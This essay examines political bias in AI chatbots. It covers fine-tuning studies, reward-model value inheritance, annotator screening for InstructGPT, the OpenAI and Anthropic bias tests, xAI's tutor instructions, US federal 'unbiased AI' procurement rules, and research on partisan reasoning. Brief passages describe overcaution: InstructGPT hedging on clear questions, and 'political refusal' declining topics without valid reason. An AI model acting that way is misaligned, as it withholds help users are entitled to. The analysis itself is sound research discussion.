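Developers train their base models on broadly similar text from the internet, so a wide gap between OpenAI's and Google's chatbots suggests that later decisions matter, though it doesn't show which ones. Some of these decisions can come after training. In an experiment by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, users saw less slant when the researchers instructed the models to take a neutral stance. Such an instruction changes a chatbot's answers without any relabeling of its training data.

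### Before and after fine-tuning

Comparing a base model with its own tuned version controls for many differences between companies. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Only a Little to the Left* for three families of open models, Falcon, Llama and Mistral, and added two commercial models from OpenAI. They took 89 political statements from the Political Compass Test and from established academic surveys of values. They used three wordings of each statement, one of which reversed its political meaning, and introduced it in ten ways. This produced 88,110 responses, mostly in free text.

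Their score also runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). It takes the share of right-wing statements a model agrees with minus the share it disagrees with, subtracts the same figure for left-wing statements, and halves the result. A model that agrees with both sides equally scores zero.

The base models scored close to zero, and the tuned versions were further left in all three families. No model was clearly on the right. This is the most direct evidence in this group of studies that something in fine-tuning moves models left. However, a model could score zero either because it is balanced or because it answers at random, and the base models seem closer to answering at random. One Llama base model scored moderately left when the researchers asked for its opinion and strongly right when they asked it to "please respond".

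Wording also affected the tuned models' answers. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, but also with a survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone. A test with only one of these statements would have misrepresented the model's economic views.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of preference labels, because fine-tuning usually includes training on example answers too, and both can shift a model's opinions in the same direction. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) examines these stages separately in Olmo 3 7B, an open model with public copies from each stage of its training.

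| Training stage completed | Total bias | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text | 17.8% | |
| Example answers | 35.8% | 18.0 points |
| Preference labels | 46.2% | 10.4 points |
| Answers a program can check | 51.5% | 5.3 points |

These figures don't show the direction of any political bias, so they can't confirm a move to the left. But in this model, preference labels accounted for less than a third of the bias added after pretraining. If political slant built up similarly, correcting preference labels could affect only part of it, and correcting the example answers might matter more.

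Findings on the effect of model size also differ. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had an average left-bias score of 9%, compared with 14% for models with 32 billion and 22% for larger ones. Faulborn and colleagues saw little difference between sizes within the Llama and Falcon families, but their models had at most 40 billion parameters, so the two findings may be compatible. Larger models often also have newer training data and different tuning, so size alone may not explain their higher scores.

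A model's political lean in survey answers does not necessarily predict how it would behave as a corrector. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that closed commercial models gave more culturally progressive answers than open-weight ones. But when the models rated news articles, they often classed neutral ones as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. If a developer used such a model to find slanted text, it would probably flag too much text as left-leaning. The model may still have recognised some of the far-right articles as right-leaning without calling them extreme.

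### What reward models inherit

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it could have leanings before it learns from any preference label. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward each model gave to every token in its vocabulary. One developer had trained a Gemma-based model and a Llama-based model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest rewards to variations of "Love", while the Llama-based model gave its highest to variations of "Freedom".

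The pattern held more widely, with Llama-based models tending to favour words about individual achievement and Gemma-based models words about relationships. The researchers found the same difference in the original language models, before preference training.

The researchers then trained reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, using identical preference data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and stabilised about a third of the way through. With around 100,000 or more preference pairs, the gap largely disappeared, but a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much data. Other researchers had trained two other reward models with a method that preserves more of the original language model, and a large gap remained between those two after more than 630,000 preference pairs.

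This is strong evidence that identical labels can produce reward models with different values. However, the values concerned are freedom and love, and a preference for either word does not clearly favor the left or the right. Christian and colleagues note that earlier research had found political bias in reward models without establishing its source.

Base models may also differ in how easily preference training changes them. *Aligning to What?* (2025) trained two base models on preferences and tested them for hidden bias linked to dialect, not politics. Most of the Mistral model's scores did not change significantly, while Llama 3's changed somewhat more. The same one-sided correction might therefore visibly shift one model and barely affect another.

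### Possible causes of a measured slant

A left-leaning score could come from at least five places.

| Possible source | How it could create a slant | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The model learns the views most common in its text | Reward models with identical preference data kept different values |
| Annotators | Their choices reward one side's answers | OpenAI's tuned models resembled its reported annotators |
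| Written policies and instructions | They tell annotators or the model how to handle contested questions | An instruction to be neutral reduced the slant users saw |
| Correction | It removes or rewrites one side's labels more often | None of these studies tested it |
| Question format | Wording, language or answer order favours one response | Scores changed with the wording and the language |

The effect of correction is particularly hard to distinguish from the annotators' own influence. Suppose a developer starts with a politically balanced pool of annotators and removes more conservatives than liberals for poor-quality work. If the published description covers only the annotators who remained, a researcher would find that the model resembles them and attribute its lean to the pool, although the removals caused it.

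Policies can also obscure the effect of correction. If reviewers must reject answers that question a scientific consensus, a reviewer who overturns a label for that reason is following the policy. Whether the resulting slant counts as an effect of the policy or of the correction is partly a matter of definition, but a developer would need to change different things in each case.

### A comparison that would isolate correction

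The direct test would train one copy of a base model on the original labels, saved before anyone corrected them, and another copy on the corrected labels, with every other setting the same. A third copy should be trained on the original labels after discarding as many at random as correction removed, because having less data can change a model by itself.

In the earlier example with 1,000 labels, the one-sided corrector discarded 60 left labels and 120 right ones, so the random version would discard 180.

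| Training labels | Left | Right | Expected reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| After one-sided correction | 440 | 380 | 0.15 |
| After random discarding | about 410 | about 410 | about 0 |

A real test would need many more labels and several training runs for each version, because runs that differ only in random settings can produce different models. Christian and colleagues' findings are a good reason to repeat everything with a second base model. The researchers could compare the reward models first, which takes less compute, and then check whether any gap grows when they use the reward models to steer a language model.

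None of the studies cited here has used a political measure to compare models trained on the same data with and without corrected labels. Christian and colleagues came closest in design, but they kept the labels fixed and changed the base model, which a test of correction would hold constant. Faulborn and colleagues compared models before and after all their tuning, which doesn't isolate the effect of correcting labels. Studies of automated cleaning methods do compare different treatments of the same preference data, so the experiment is feasible and would mainly need an added political test.

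The main obstacle to the comparison is getting the original labels, because public datasets rarely keep the work of rejected annotators. Developers have these records for their own models and could run the comparison privately.

A clear difference between the trained models would show that correction had changed them, but not whether the change was unfair. In the earlier variant with more motivated labels on the right, even perfect correction would produce a reward gap of about 0.25 in favour of the left, which is larger than the gap from the one-sided corrector. Researchers would again need an outside reference to tell perfect correction from one-sided correction.

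## How developers decide what counts as bias

Comparing models trained with and without corrected labels would require records that developers mostly keep private. Some developers have published the standards they give to annotators and grading models, and journalists have obtained others. These documents are good evidence of what a company told people to look for, but they rarely show the corrections themselves, including which labels anyone changed. The main exception is annotator screening, which OpenAI described in some detail in 2022.

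### Screening annotators for InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. OpenAI found them through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It tested candidates to select annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful answers.

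Candidates marked texts as sensitive or not and ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels and rankings. "Sensitive" meant anything that could cause strong negative feelings, and the researchers' examples included political material. Candidates also wrote answers to some delicate prompts, and the researchers graded these answers from 1 to 7. Candidates then said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels and an average grade of 6, but they treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively.

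Selecting labellers by how often they agree with the researchers acts as correction before any training label exists, because rejecting a candidate excludes every label that person would have given. Suppose a ranking test has 100 items, 20 of them political, and two equally careful candidates each match the researchers on 80% of the non-political items. The first shares the researchers' politics, such as support for rent caps, and also matches them on 80% of the political items, while the second matches them on only 40%. Their expected scores are 80% and 72%.

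Because scores vary by chance, about 91% of candidates like the first would pass a strict 75% cutoff, but only 28% of candidates like the second would. If the applicants were evenly divided between the two types, 77% of those hired would share the researchers' politics. This share depends heavily on how many of the test items are political. With five instead of 20, it would be about 53%.

These numbers are invented, and the paper doesn't report how many candidates failed or how much of the test was political. Annotators can also mark a political text as sensitive without taking a side. But Sap and colleagues found that annotators' attitudes predicted which posts they considered racist or offensive, so a sensitivity test could select for those attitudes even if it included no questions about them.

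Some evidence suggests that the screening made little difference to general judgments of quality. A second group of annotators, whom OpenAI hired from the same vendors without testing, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened annotators. They also agreed with each other slightly more often, 77% of the time compared with 73%. These results are reassuring about ordinary tasks such as drafting and brainstorming, which made up most of the prompts, but they are weak evidence about contested political questions, where a difference between the groups could disappear in the average.

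The researchers continued to influence the labels after hiring the annotators. They wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model was partly aligned to their own preferences. Most comparisons had only one annotator, so disagreement would often have gone unnoticed. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical reading of the project, observes that OpenAI's description of how it trained its annotators could almost describe how it trained the model.

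Instructions to annotators can affect how a model answers users. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a simple question had a fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they had told annotators to reward "epistemic humility", and the reward model had learned to favour hedging. A political instruction could affect answers in the same way, even if nobody intended it to be political.

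Only 19 of OpenAI's annotators answered a voluntary, anonymous survey, and the published results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not politics. The resemblance that Santurkar and colleagues noticed between these annotators and OpenAI's later models is therefore based on fewer than half of a small team. Only 17% of the respondents were American, so asking about Democrats and Republicans would have revealed little about most of them.

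### OpenAI's test of political bias

Developers now publish definitions of political bias, mainly for testing finished models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. A model, GPT-5 thinking, scores the answers for five kinds of bias.

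| Kind of bias | Example in an answer about rent caps |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Putting the user's phrase "housing crisis" in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the user's description of landlords as parasites |
| Personal political expression | "I think cities should cap rents" |
| Asymmetric coverage | Describing the benefits to tenants but not the effect on construction |
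| Political refusal | Declining to discuss rent caps without a valid reason |

OpenAI scores bias from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It gives worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. It found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts, and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts affected the models more than charged conservative prompts did.

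OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. The figure is low largely because most people ask about other things. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, touched on politics, public policy or social issues in one recent week. If the same share of ChatGPT's responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones. That is still low, but it is a better measure of neutrality on political questions.

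Several of OpenAI's choices could favour one side. The company wrote the reference answers that it used to develop the scoring instructions and check the grader, and based them on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models under test. If it tends to treat one side's language as neutral, it could use that language in its answers and fail to penalise it when grading.

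The prompts are not close equivalents either. In one example, the "liberal neutral" question is why conservatives oppose immigrants coming across the southern border, and the "conservative neutral" question is about the biggest costs of an open border. Direct answers to both would consist mostly of arguments for restricting immigration. This makes differences in results between liberal and conservative prompts hard to interpret. The stronger effect of charged liberal prompts may reflect a weakness in the models, but those prompts might be more provocative, or the grader might detect that kind of bias more readily.

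Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argued that the details of OpenAI's paper did not match its stated goal of objectivity. The criticism is partly fair, because three of the paper's five categories of bias concern the model's manner towards the user or its willingness to answer, and a model could do well on those while still presenting facts selectively. But another category, asymmetric coverage, does concern the choice of facts, and OpenAI found it to be among the most common forms of bias.

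### Anthropic's even-handedness score

Anthropic defines political bias by comparing a model's answers to two prompts that request help on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. The main score, even-handedness, depends on whether the two answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Separate scores record whether the model acknowledges opposing views and whether it refuses the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers.

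| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic describes the differences among the top four models as very small. It tested its own models with the standing instructions used on Claude.ai, which at the time included guidance on political neutrality, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without standing instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that these instructions can make an appreciable difference. Their absence might explain some of GPT-5's lower score, although Gemini came first without them.

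To check its grader, Anthropic had other models score a subsample. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness judgments, while human graders in a similar exercise reached 85% agreement. So the models applied the standard more consistently than people did, but they may also make the same mistakes as each other. People with different politics will probably disagree on some pairs, and their disagreement can be evidence that a pair is hard to judge.

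The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The graders were disagreeing about what counts as bias. If a model writes a persuasive essay for rent caps but answers the opposite request with a polite summary of the debate, one grader may accept the summary as neutral while the other may count it as unequal help.

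The even-handedness score does not show which side benefits when a pair fails. If the score is the share of pairs that pass, Sonnet 4.5's 94% means about 81 pairs were uneven. The score would be the same whether those pairs split 41 to 40 between left and right or 75 to 6. A model could score high even if its errors mostly favour one side, much as the 1,000-label corrector had equal precision on both sides but unequal recall.

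Anthropic uses its idea of neutrality in training as well as testing. Its "character training" rewards responses that are closer to a written list of traits. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal", and another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside progressive viewpoints. This training can influence a model without any annotator choosing between two political answers, but someone or something still has to judge how close each response comes to the trait. Anthropic's post about the method does not describe how the company checks those judgments for political lean.

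Later scores are higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October 2026 Anthropic reported 99% for three newer models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That site, which is largely machine-run, checked five Anthropic pages and found no number of pairs, grader or margin of error for the new result. In its own test of two of the models, outside graders passed 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. These results are broadly encouraging, but 36 pairs are too few to confirm a figure as high as 99%, and the test had a different design.

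### Where the two definitions conflict

OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions of bias agree on many cases, but a model could satisfy one and fail the other. For example, a model might enthusiastically support whatever the user already believes about rent caps. It could score well on Anthropic's measure of even-handedness, because supporters and opponents would get equally detailed and well-argued answers, but OpenAI's test would penalise it for escalating the user's views.

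Conversely, a model might always give one balanced paragraph for each side, even when a user asks for help with a campaign speech. It would probably do well on most of OpenAI's categories but could fail under Anthropic's definition, because it doesn't help users on either side with the task they set. A reviewer correcting preference labels would need to know which behaviour the developer wants before deciding whether the annotator chose the better answer.

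How companies compare also depends on how bias is defined. Users in the experiment that Harrison describes saw the second-strongest left lean in xAI's models, yet xAI's Grok 4 was among the most even-handed in Anthropic's test. The experiments used different versions and prompts, so the results don't directly contradict each other. A model can also help both sides equally when users ask for it and still lean to one side when they ask a neutral question.

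### xAI's instructions to its tutors

OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents describe bias in general terms. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'*, based on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees, reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its annotators more specific political targets. A training document still in use in early 2025 told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" when rating Grok's answers. It described wokeness as attention to important social issues, especially racial and social justice, and said this attention had become "a breeding ground for bias".

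The document included sample answers with verdicts. It said that the question of whether white people can be affected by racism should be answered with "a hard yes", and classed an answer that described racism's effects on marginalised groups as a violation of xAI's principles. People disagree about this question partly because some define racism as individual prejudice and others as a system of disadvantage. A tutor who followed the verdict would have to treat one side's definition as a fault.

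Some of the examples were less partisan. One was a question about whether misgendering people or a nuclear war would cause more harm, and the recommended answer was that misgendering could be hurtful but that the scale of harm was very different. Many people on the left would accept that answer. The document also told tutors to prioritise being unbiased and not to moralise. A generous reading is that xAI was trying to counter a left lean it saw in other chatbots.

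Four workers nevertheless felt that xAI's methods heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one said the training process appeared designed to filter out tutors with more left-leaning views. If so, selecting tutors this way would be a one-sided correction, like the screening in the rent-control example but with the sides reversed. However, this is one anonymous worker's impression, and Business Insider reports no figures on who left or failed. Another worker, with previous experience in the industry, said the work was very normal. xAI did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

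The documents are good evidence of what xAI told tutors to do, but not of how those instructions affected Grok. Users in Harrison's report still thought Grok leaned left, and it also appeared to lean left in the Washington Post's test. The instructions may have reduced the lean, or they may have had little effect compared with the rest of the training.

xAI also tried to influence Grok without using annotators. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that xAI had changed Grok's internal instructions so that it would assume viewpoints from the media were biased. It would therefore be a mistake to treat every visible shift in Grok's politics as a result of its tutors' work.

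### Deciding which questions have two sides

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all have to decide when balance is appropriate. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives when there is no "empirical or moral consensus". xAI warned in an onboarding document against saying that both sides have merit "when, in fact, they do not". None of these rules specifies which questions call for balance, so the people who write examples and review difficult cases have to decide.

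Some cases are easy to judge, such as an example in OpenAI's instructions to the InstructGPT annotators in which a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. She has not been to jail, which a reviewer of any party can check, so a truthful answer should reject the premise. xAI's question about racism is harder because the facts depend partly on which definition the reviewer accepts.

Reviewers may disagree about whether a label on a rent control question is biased. One might treat the effect of rent caps on new construction as an established finding and overturn a label that favoured an answer omitting it. Another might consider the size of the effect uncertain and let the label stand. Both could sincerely believe they were following the same instruction. If a company's reviewers more readily treat one side's preferred findings as settled, their corrections will be one-sided even though the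 company's written rule mentions no party.

A company's sample answers show what it counts as bias more clearly than its general principles do. "Be unbiased," for example, appears in xAI's guidance but would fit easily into OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Annotators probably rely on the sample answers when the principles are vague.

### Federal rules on "unbiased AI"

The US government has also begun to define political bias for companies that sell it AI. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that set two standards for models the government uses, truth seeking and "ideological neutrality". According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the order's definition of bias tends to favor the government's own position on contentious issues, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

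That detail could affect which labels developers correct. Suppose annotators compare two equally accurate answers about a company's diversity programme, one sympathetic and one critical. If Axios' reading is right, a developer trying to comply would have a specific reason to question labels that favour the sympathetic answer, but no equally specific reason to question those that favour the critical one. A future administration could reverse the emphasis, but the standard would still come from the government in power.

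There is still a reasonable case for a neutrality requirement. Public agencies serve people of every party, and an agency whose chatbot argued for one side would be using public money to persuade them. Many users in both parties think popular models lean left. The companies also accept neutrality in principle as a standard for themselves, so a buyer who asks them to meet it is not obviously being partisan. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT should not have political bias "in any direction", and Anthropic argues that a model which unfairly advantages certain views fails to respect users' independence.

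The principles are difficult to enforce. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on them in December 2025, which individual agencies then had to apply. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its purchasing staff a letter on the subject, but gave its contracting officers the final say on how the letter affects particular contracts. Two officers could plausibly reach different conclusions about the same model.

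The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, went further and drafted a standard contract clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for AI capabilities in general. According to Jenner & Block, it required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system followed the unbiased AI principles. A revised draft in June removed the words "commercial efforts", so contractors would have to ensure that the system followed the principles. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* adds that the June draft required contractors to ensure that models were "developed and monitored" according to the principles.

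The word "developed" could cover label correction, which is part of developing a model. But many contractors sell services built on another company's model and have never seen its training labels. Jenner & Block note that the model's developer may have no government contract and may not know that it is supporting one. These contractors would probably have to rely on the developer's published bias scores and the choices behind them.

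Industry groups objected that the standard was too vague. ACT (2026), commenting on behalf of small technology businesses, asked GSA to disclose how it would evaluate models against the principles. A legal commentary published by LexBlog also found ambiguity in the first draft's terms for evaluating models and fixing those that failed. The objection is convincing because OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests can disagree about the same behaviour. A developer that doesn't know which kind of test an agency will use might correct labels cautiously, removing anything an official could conceivably call woke. Those corrections would be one-sided even if the agency had planned to judge both sides equally.

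GSA released the final clause in October 2026, and it took effect on October 19. According to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, contractors must check subcontractors, document those checks and report material violations within 72 hours. They must also provide documentation when compliance depends on how a model is configured. None of these duties would by itself reveal which labels a developer had corrected. The clause defines a "fully open model" as one whose code, parameters, and training, validation and testing datasets are public, but the definition alone does not require anyone to publish them.

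### Evidence of institutional leaning

A company's politics, its customers and the government it deals with could all influence the standard it uses to correct labels, but little evidence connects them to particular decisions.

A company's politics is the most obvious possible influence on what its developers count as bias. Urfi (2026) pointed out in *Választási információkat nyújt az amerikaiaknak a Claude* that Anthropic was spending considerable sums on candidates it favoured while offering impartial election information through Claude. That spending gives outsiders a reason to check the company's claims of neutrality, but it doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic judged political labels differently as a result. Similarly, Musk's well-known opinions make xAI's instructions unsurprising, but the training document is much stronger evidence than his opinions.

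Commercial incentives can conflict. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist, told Business Insider that companies have an incentive to make chatbots acceptable to advertisers, which might encourage them to avoid controversy. Otto Kässi, who has studied data annotation, saw xAI's approach as a way to distinguish Grok from its competitors and reach a particular audience. A company that wants customers from both parties has a strong reason to avoid any visible political lean, especially around elections. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that politics came up in about 10% of American Claude.ai conversations on Election Day.

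Since 2025, political pressure on AI developers in the United States has come mainly from the right. Tech Policy Press describes AI companies as defending themselves against accusations that their models are biased against conservatives. Fortune (2025) discussed Anthropic's publication of its even-handedness results in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". The timing suggests the company had an additional reason to publicise its work, but before the administration's executive order on the subject, Anthropic had already been training models on traits related to neutrality since early 2024 and reporting assessments of political bias since February 2025.

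These pressures could also offset one another. Staff who lean left might miss some motivated labels that favor their own side, while managers worried about federal contracts might ask for stricter review of the same labels. The result could be roughly balanced, or it could tilt left on some topics and right on others. Someone could know the direction of each pressure without knowing its size.

Outside review helps a little. Anthropic is working with three organisations, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University and the Foundation for American Innovation, on a review of how its models handle freedom of expression. OpenAI reports that it has held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. These groups may well notice slanted answers that a company's own staff would miss. But they are responding to the model's behaviour, and they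 would need the original labels, the label reviewers' decisions and the reasons for those decisions to find out whether more sound labels had been overturned on one political side than the other.

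## Whether unequal correction can be justified

Outsiders who obtained those records might find that a developer had flagged twice as many labels favouring the right as labels favouring the left. The corrector may have been one-sided, or annotators may have given more faulty labels favouring the right. Research on partisan psychology, social media and reward models bears on which explanation is more plausible, though almost none of it directly concerns label correction.

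### Why flag counts fit both explanations

The corrector in the 1,000-label example flagged 120 right labels and 60 left ones. An even-handed corrector could produce the same counts if the right labels contained more faults.

| Right / left | One-sided corrector | Even-handed corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated labels | 100 / 100 | 140 / 20 |
| Share of motivated labels flagged | 80% / 40% | 60% / 60% |
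| Share of sound labels flagged | 10% / 5% | 10% / 10% |
| Total flags | 120 / 60 | 120 / 60 |

Discarding the flagged labels leaves 440 on the left and 380 on the right, whether or not the faults were equal. If they were equal, the correction went too far against the right. If they were unequal, as in the last column, a perfect corrector would have left 480 on the left and 360 on the right, so the correction did not go far enough.

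An auditor who compared only precision, the share of flags that are correct, would suspect the even-handed corrector rather than the one-sided one. The one-sided corrector is correct on two thirds of its flags on both sides. The even-handed corrector is correct on 70% of its flags on the right but only 20% on the left, because there are so few motivated left labels to find.

One side's labels can contain more faults even if its supporters are no more biased. Suppose each annotator in the pool of 70 supporters and 30 opponents of rent caps gives ten labels, two of which are motivated and favour their own side. The pool then produces 140 motivated labels for caps and 60 against. This would justify flagging more than twice as many labels for caps as against them.

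### The dispute over equal bias

A developer might still want to know whether liberals or conservatives are more prone to motivated judgment. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, combined 51 experiments with 18,815 American participants. Each experiment presented nearly identical information in a form that either supported or challenged a participant's politics. In one of the best known, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated the methods of invented studies on whether it deters murder. Both groups rated the same methods higher when the results supported their own view. Other experiments described the same policy but varied which party was said to back it.

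In experiments of this kind, liberals and conservatives were on average about equally biased. The average partisan effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. Effects of this size each account for about 6% of the variation in people's ratings. The average difference between the two groups within a study was 0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.020 to 0.038).

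Results vary widely around the average, even on a single topic. In one gun control experiment, liberals favoured information that suited their own side (0.27), while conservatives favoured information that suited liberals (−0.25). In another, both groups favoured their own side, conservatives (0.54) more strongly than liberals (0.33). Ditto and colleagues estimate that in most studies the true difference in bias between the two groups would fall between −0.175 and 0.175, so either side could be the more biased one in a particular dataset.

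In *False Equivalence*, Baron and Jost (2019) rejected the conclusion that liberals and conservatives are equally biased. They argued that researchers had chosen the issues and materials for other purposes, in ways that tended to avoid differences between the two groups. They also argued that the measured effect was not an irrational bias, and that it makes no sense to discuss bias without a standard of accuracy. In their view, the evidence that liberals are more in the habit of thinking carefully better reflects current American politics.

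Ditto et al. (2019) replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that the studies benefited from having other purposes, because researchers who weren't comparing the two sides had little reason to favour either. They also doubted that anyone could define a representative sample of all political issues. That seems fair, but a developer could sample the issues in its own dataset, which is a narrower problem.

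The two camps are partly answering different questions. Ditto et al. distinguish rationality, which is about how people reach a judgment, from accuracy, which is about whether the judgment is right. They accept that one side could hold more accurate beliefs without reasoning any better, perhaps because its media are more reliable. So even if both sides were equally biased, one could produce more wrong labels. When a label depends on a fact, a corrector can judge it by its accuracy without settling whether the two sides are equally biased.

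### Different beliefs without different motives

People can also disagree about evidence because they started with different beliefs. Suppose an answer cites a study finding that rent caps reduce construction. Two annotators know nothing else about the study and give it a 50% chance of being reliable. They assume that a reliable study always finds the truth and that an unreliable one reports a reduction half the time. From earlier reading, one thinks there is an 80% chance that caps reduce construction, and the other thinks the chance is 20%.

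Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a 62% probability that the study is reliable for the first annotator (0.8 / 1.3) and 29% for the second (0.2 / 0.7). They rate the same study very differently, though neither has let wishful thinking affect the calculation.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, make this kind of objection to the two standard experimental designs. Changing a study's result, or the party that endorses a policy, can change how plausible or trustworthy the information seems to participants, as well as whether they like it. When it does, the experiment cannot show that motivation caused the difference in ratings.

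Ditto and colleagues tried to limit this problem by excluding studies that measured only people's general attitudes after reading the evidence, and keeping those in which participants judged the information itself. But the two annotators above were judging the information itself, and they still differed for rational reasons. Ditto et al. also argue that someone who accepts evidence only when it fits their beliefs could never learn that they were wrong. Their defence is stronger when people can inspect a study's methods than when they know only its result. They accept that people who know little about a subject can reasonably rely on their prior beliefs.

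They also cite three experiments whose results are hard to explain by prior beliefs. Participants judged the same ambiguous ballot mark, dirty campaign trick or protest video differently depending on which side benefited. Believing that one's own party is more honest is no reason to judge an identical trick less dirty. However, the partisan effects in the meta-analysis were 0.37 for the protest, 0.19 for the tricks and only 0.04 for the ballots. The ballot experiment therefore offers little support for the argument, though it had only 100 participants.

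In a newer experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* (2026), Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski gave more than 600 Americans a fake personality test and randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged whether statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" were true. They more readily accepted statements that flattered their team. Because the teams were assigned at random, prior knowledge could not explain the difference.

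This is good evidence that loyalty alone can affect judgments of fact. It does not show how much of the disagreement between real partisans comes from loyalty, or whether the left or the right is more affected.

Reviewers have prior beliefs too. *People rely on their existing political beliefs to identify election misinformation* (2026) reports on 38 participants who kept digital diaries during Australia's 2025 federal election and collected 254 examples of what they considered misinformation. Their most common reason for judging something to be misinformation was that it contradicted what they already knew (28%), followed by perceived bias (22%). A reviewer who works this way could overturn more labels on one side without meaning to help the other.

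### Neutral rules with unequal results

Social media companies have faced a similar accusation for years, because they suspend more conservative accounts than liberal ones. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a study in *Nature* that Mosleh co-wrote. The researchers sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half for Trump and half for Biden. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

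The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. Professional fact-checkers rated the sites, but the researchers got a similar result using ratings from politically balanced groups of laypeople. In *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, Mosleh and Rand calculated such ratings by averaging the scores from Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning people separately, then averaging the two figures, so that each party had equal weight however many of its supporters took part. MIT Sloan reports that the pattern held even when only Republican laypeople judged the sites.

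A neutral rule against low-quality news would therefore have affected the Trump group more. The study does not show that Twitter applied such a rule neutrally, and Mosleh states that the analysis cannot rule out bias by the platforms. The similarity between the two ratios is suggestive, but the researchers did not know why Twitter suspended each account.

*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) looks at individual posts. It covers 218,382 Community Notes proposed on English-language X posts between January 2023 and June 2024. Users propose these corrective notes, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

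| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.1% | 39.9% |
| Proposed notes rated helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Share of helpful notes | 69.8% | 30.2% |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. Republicans didn't post more, since Democrats accounted for more of the posts in a random sample of 474,394. If the imbalance came from too many Democrats writing notes, the requirement for agreement should have reduced it, but the Republican share of notes rose from 60% before that requirement to 70% after it.

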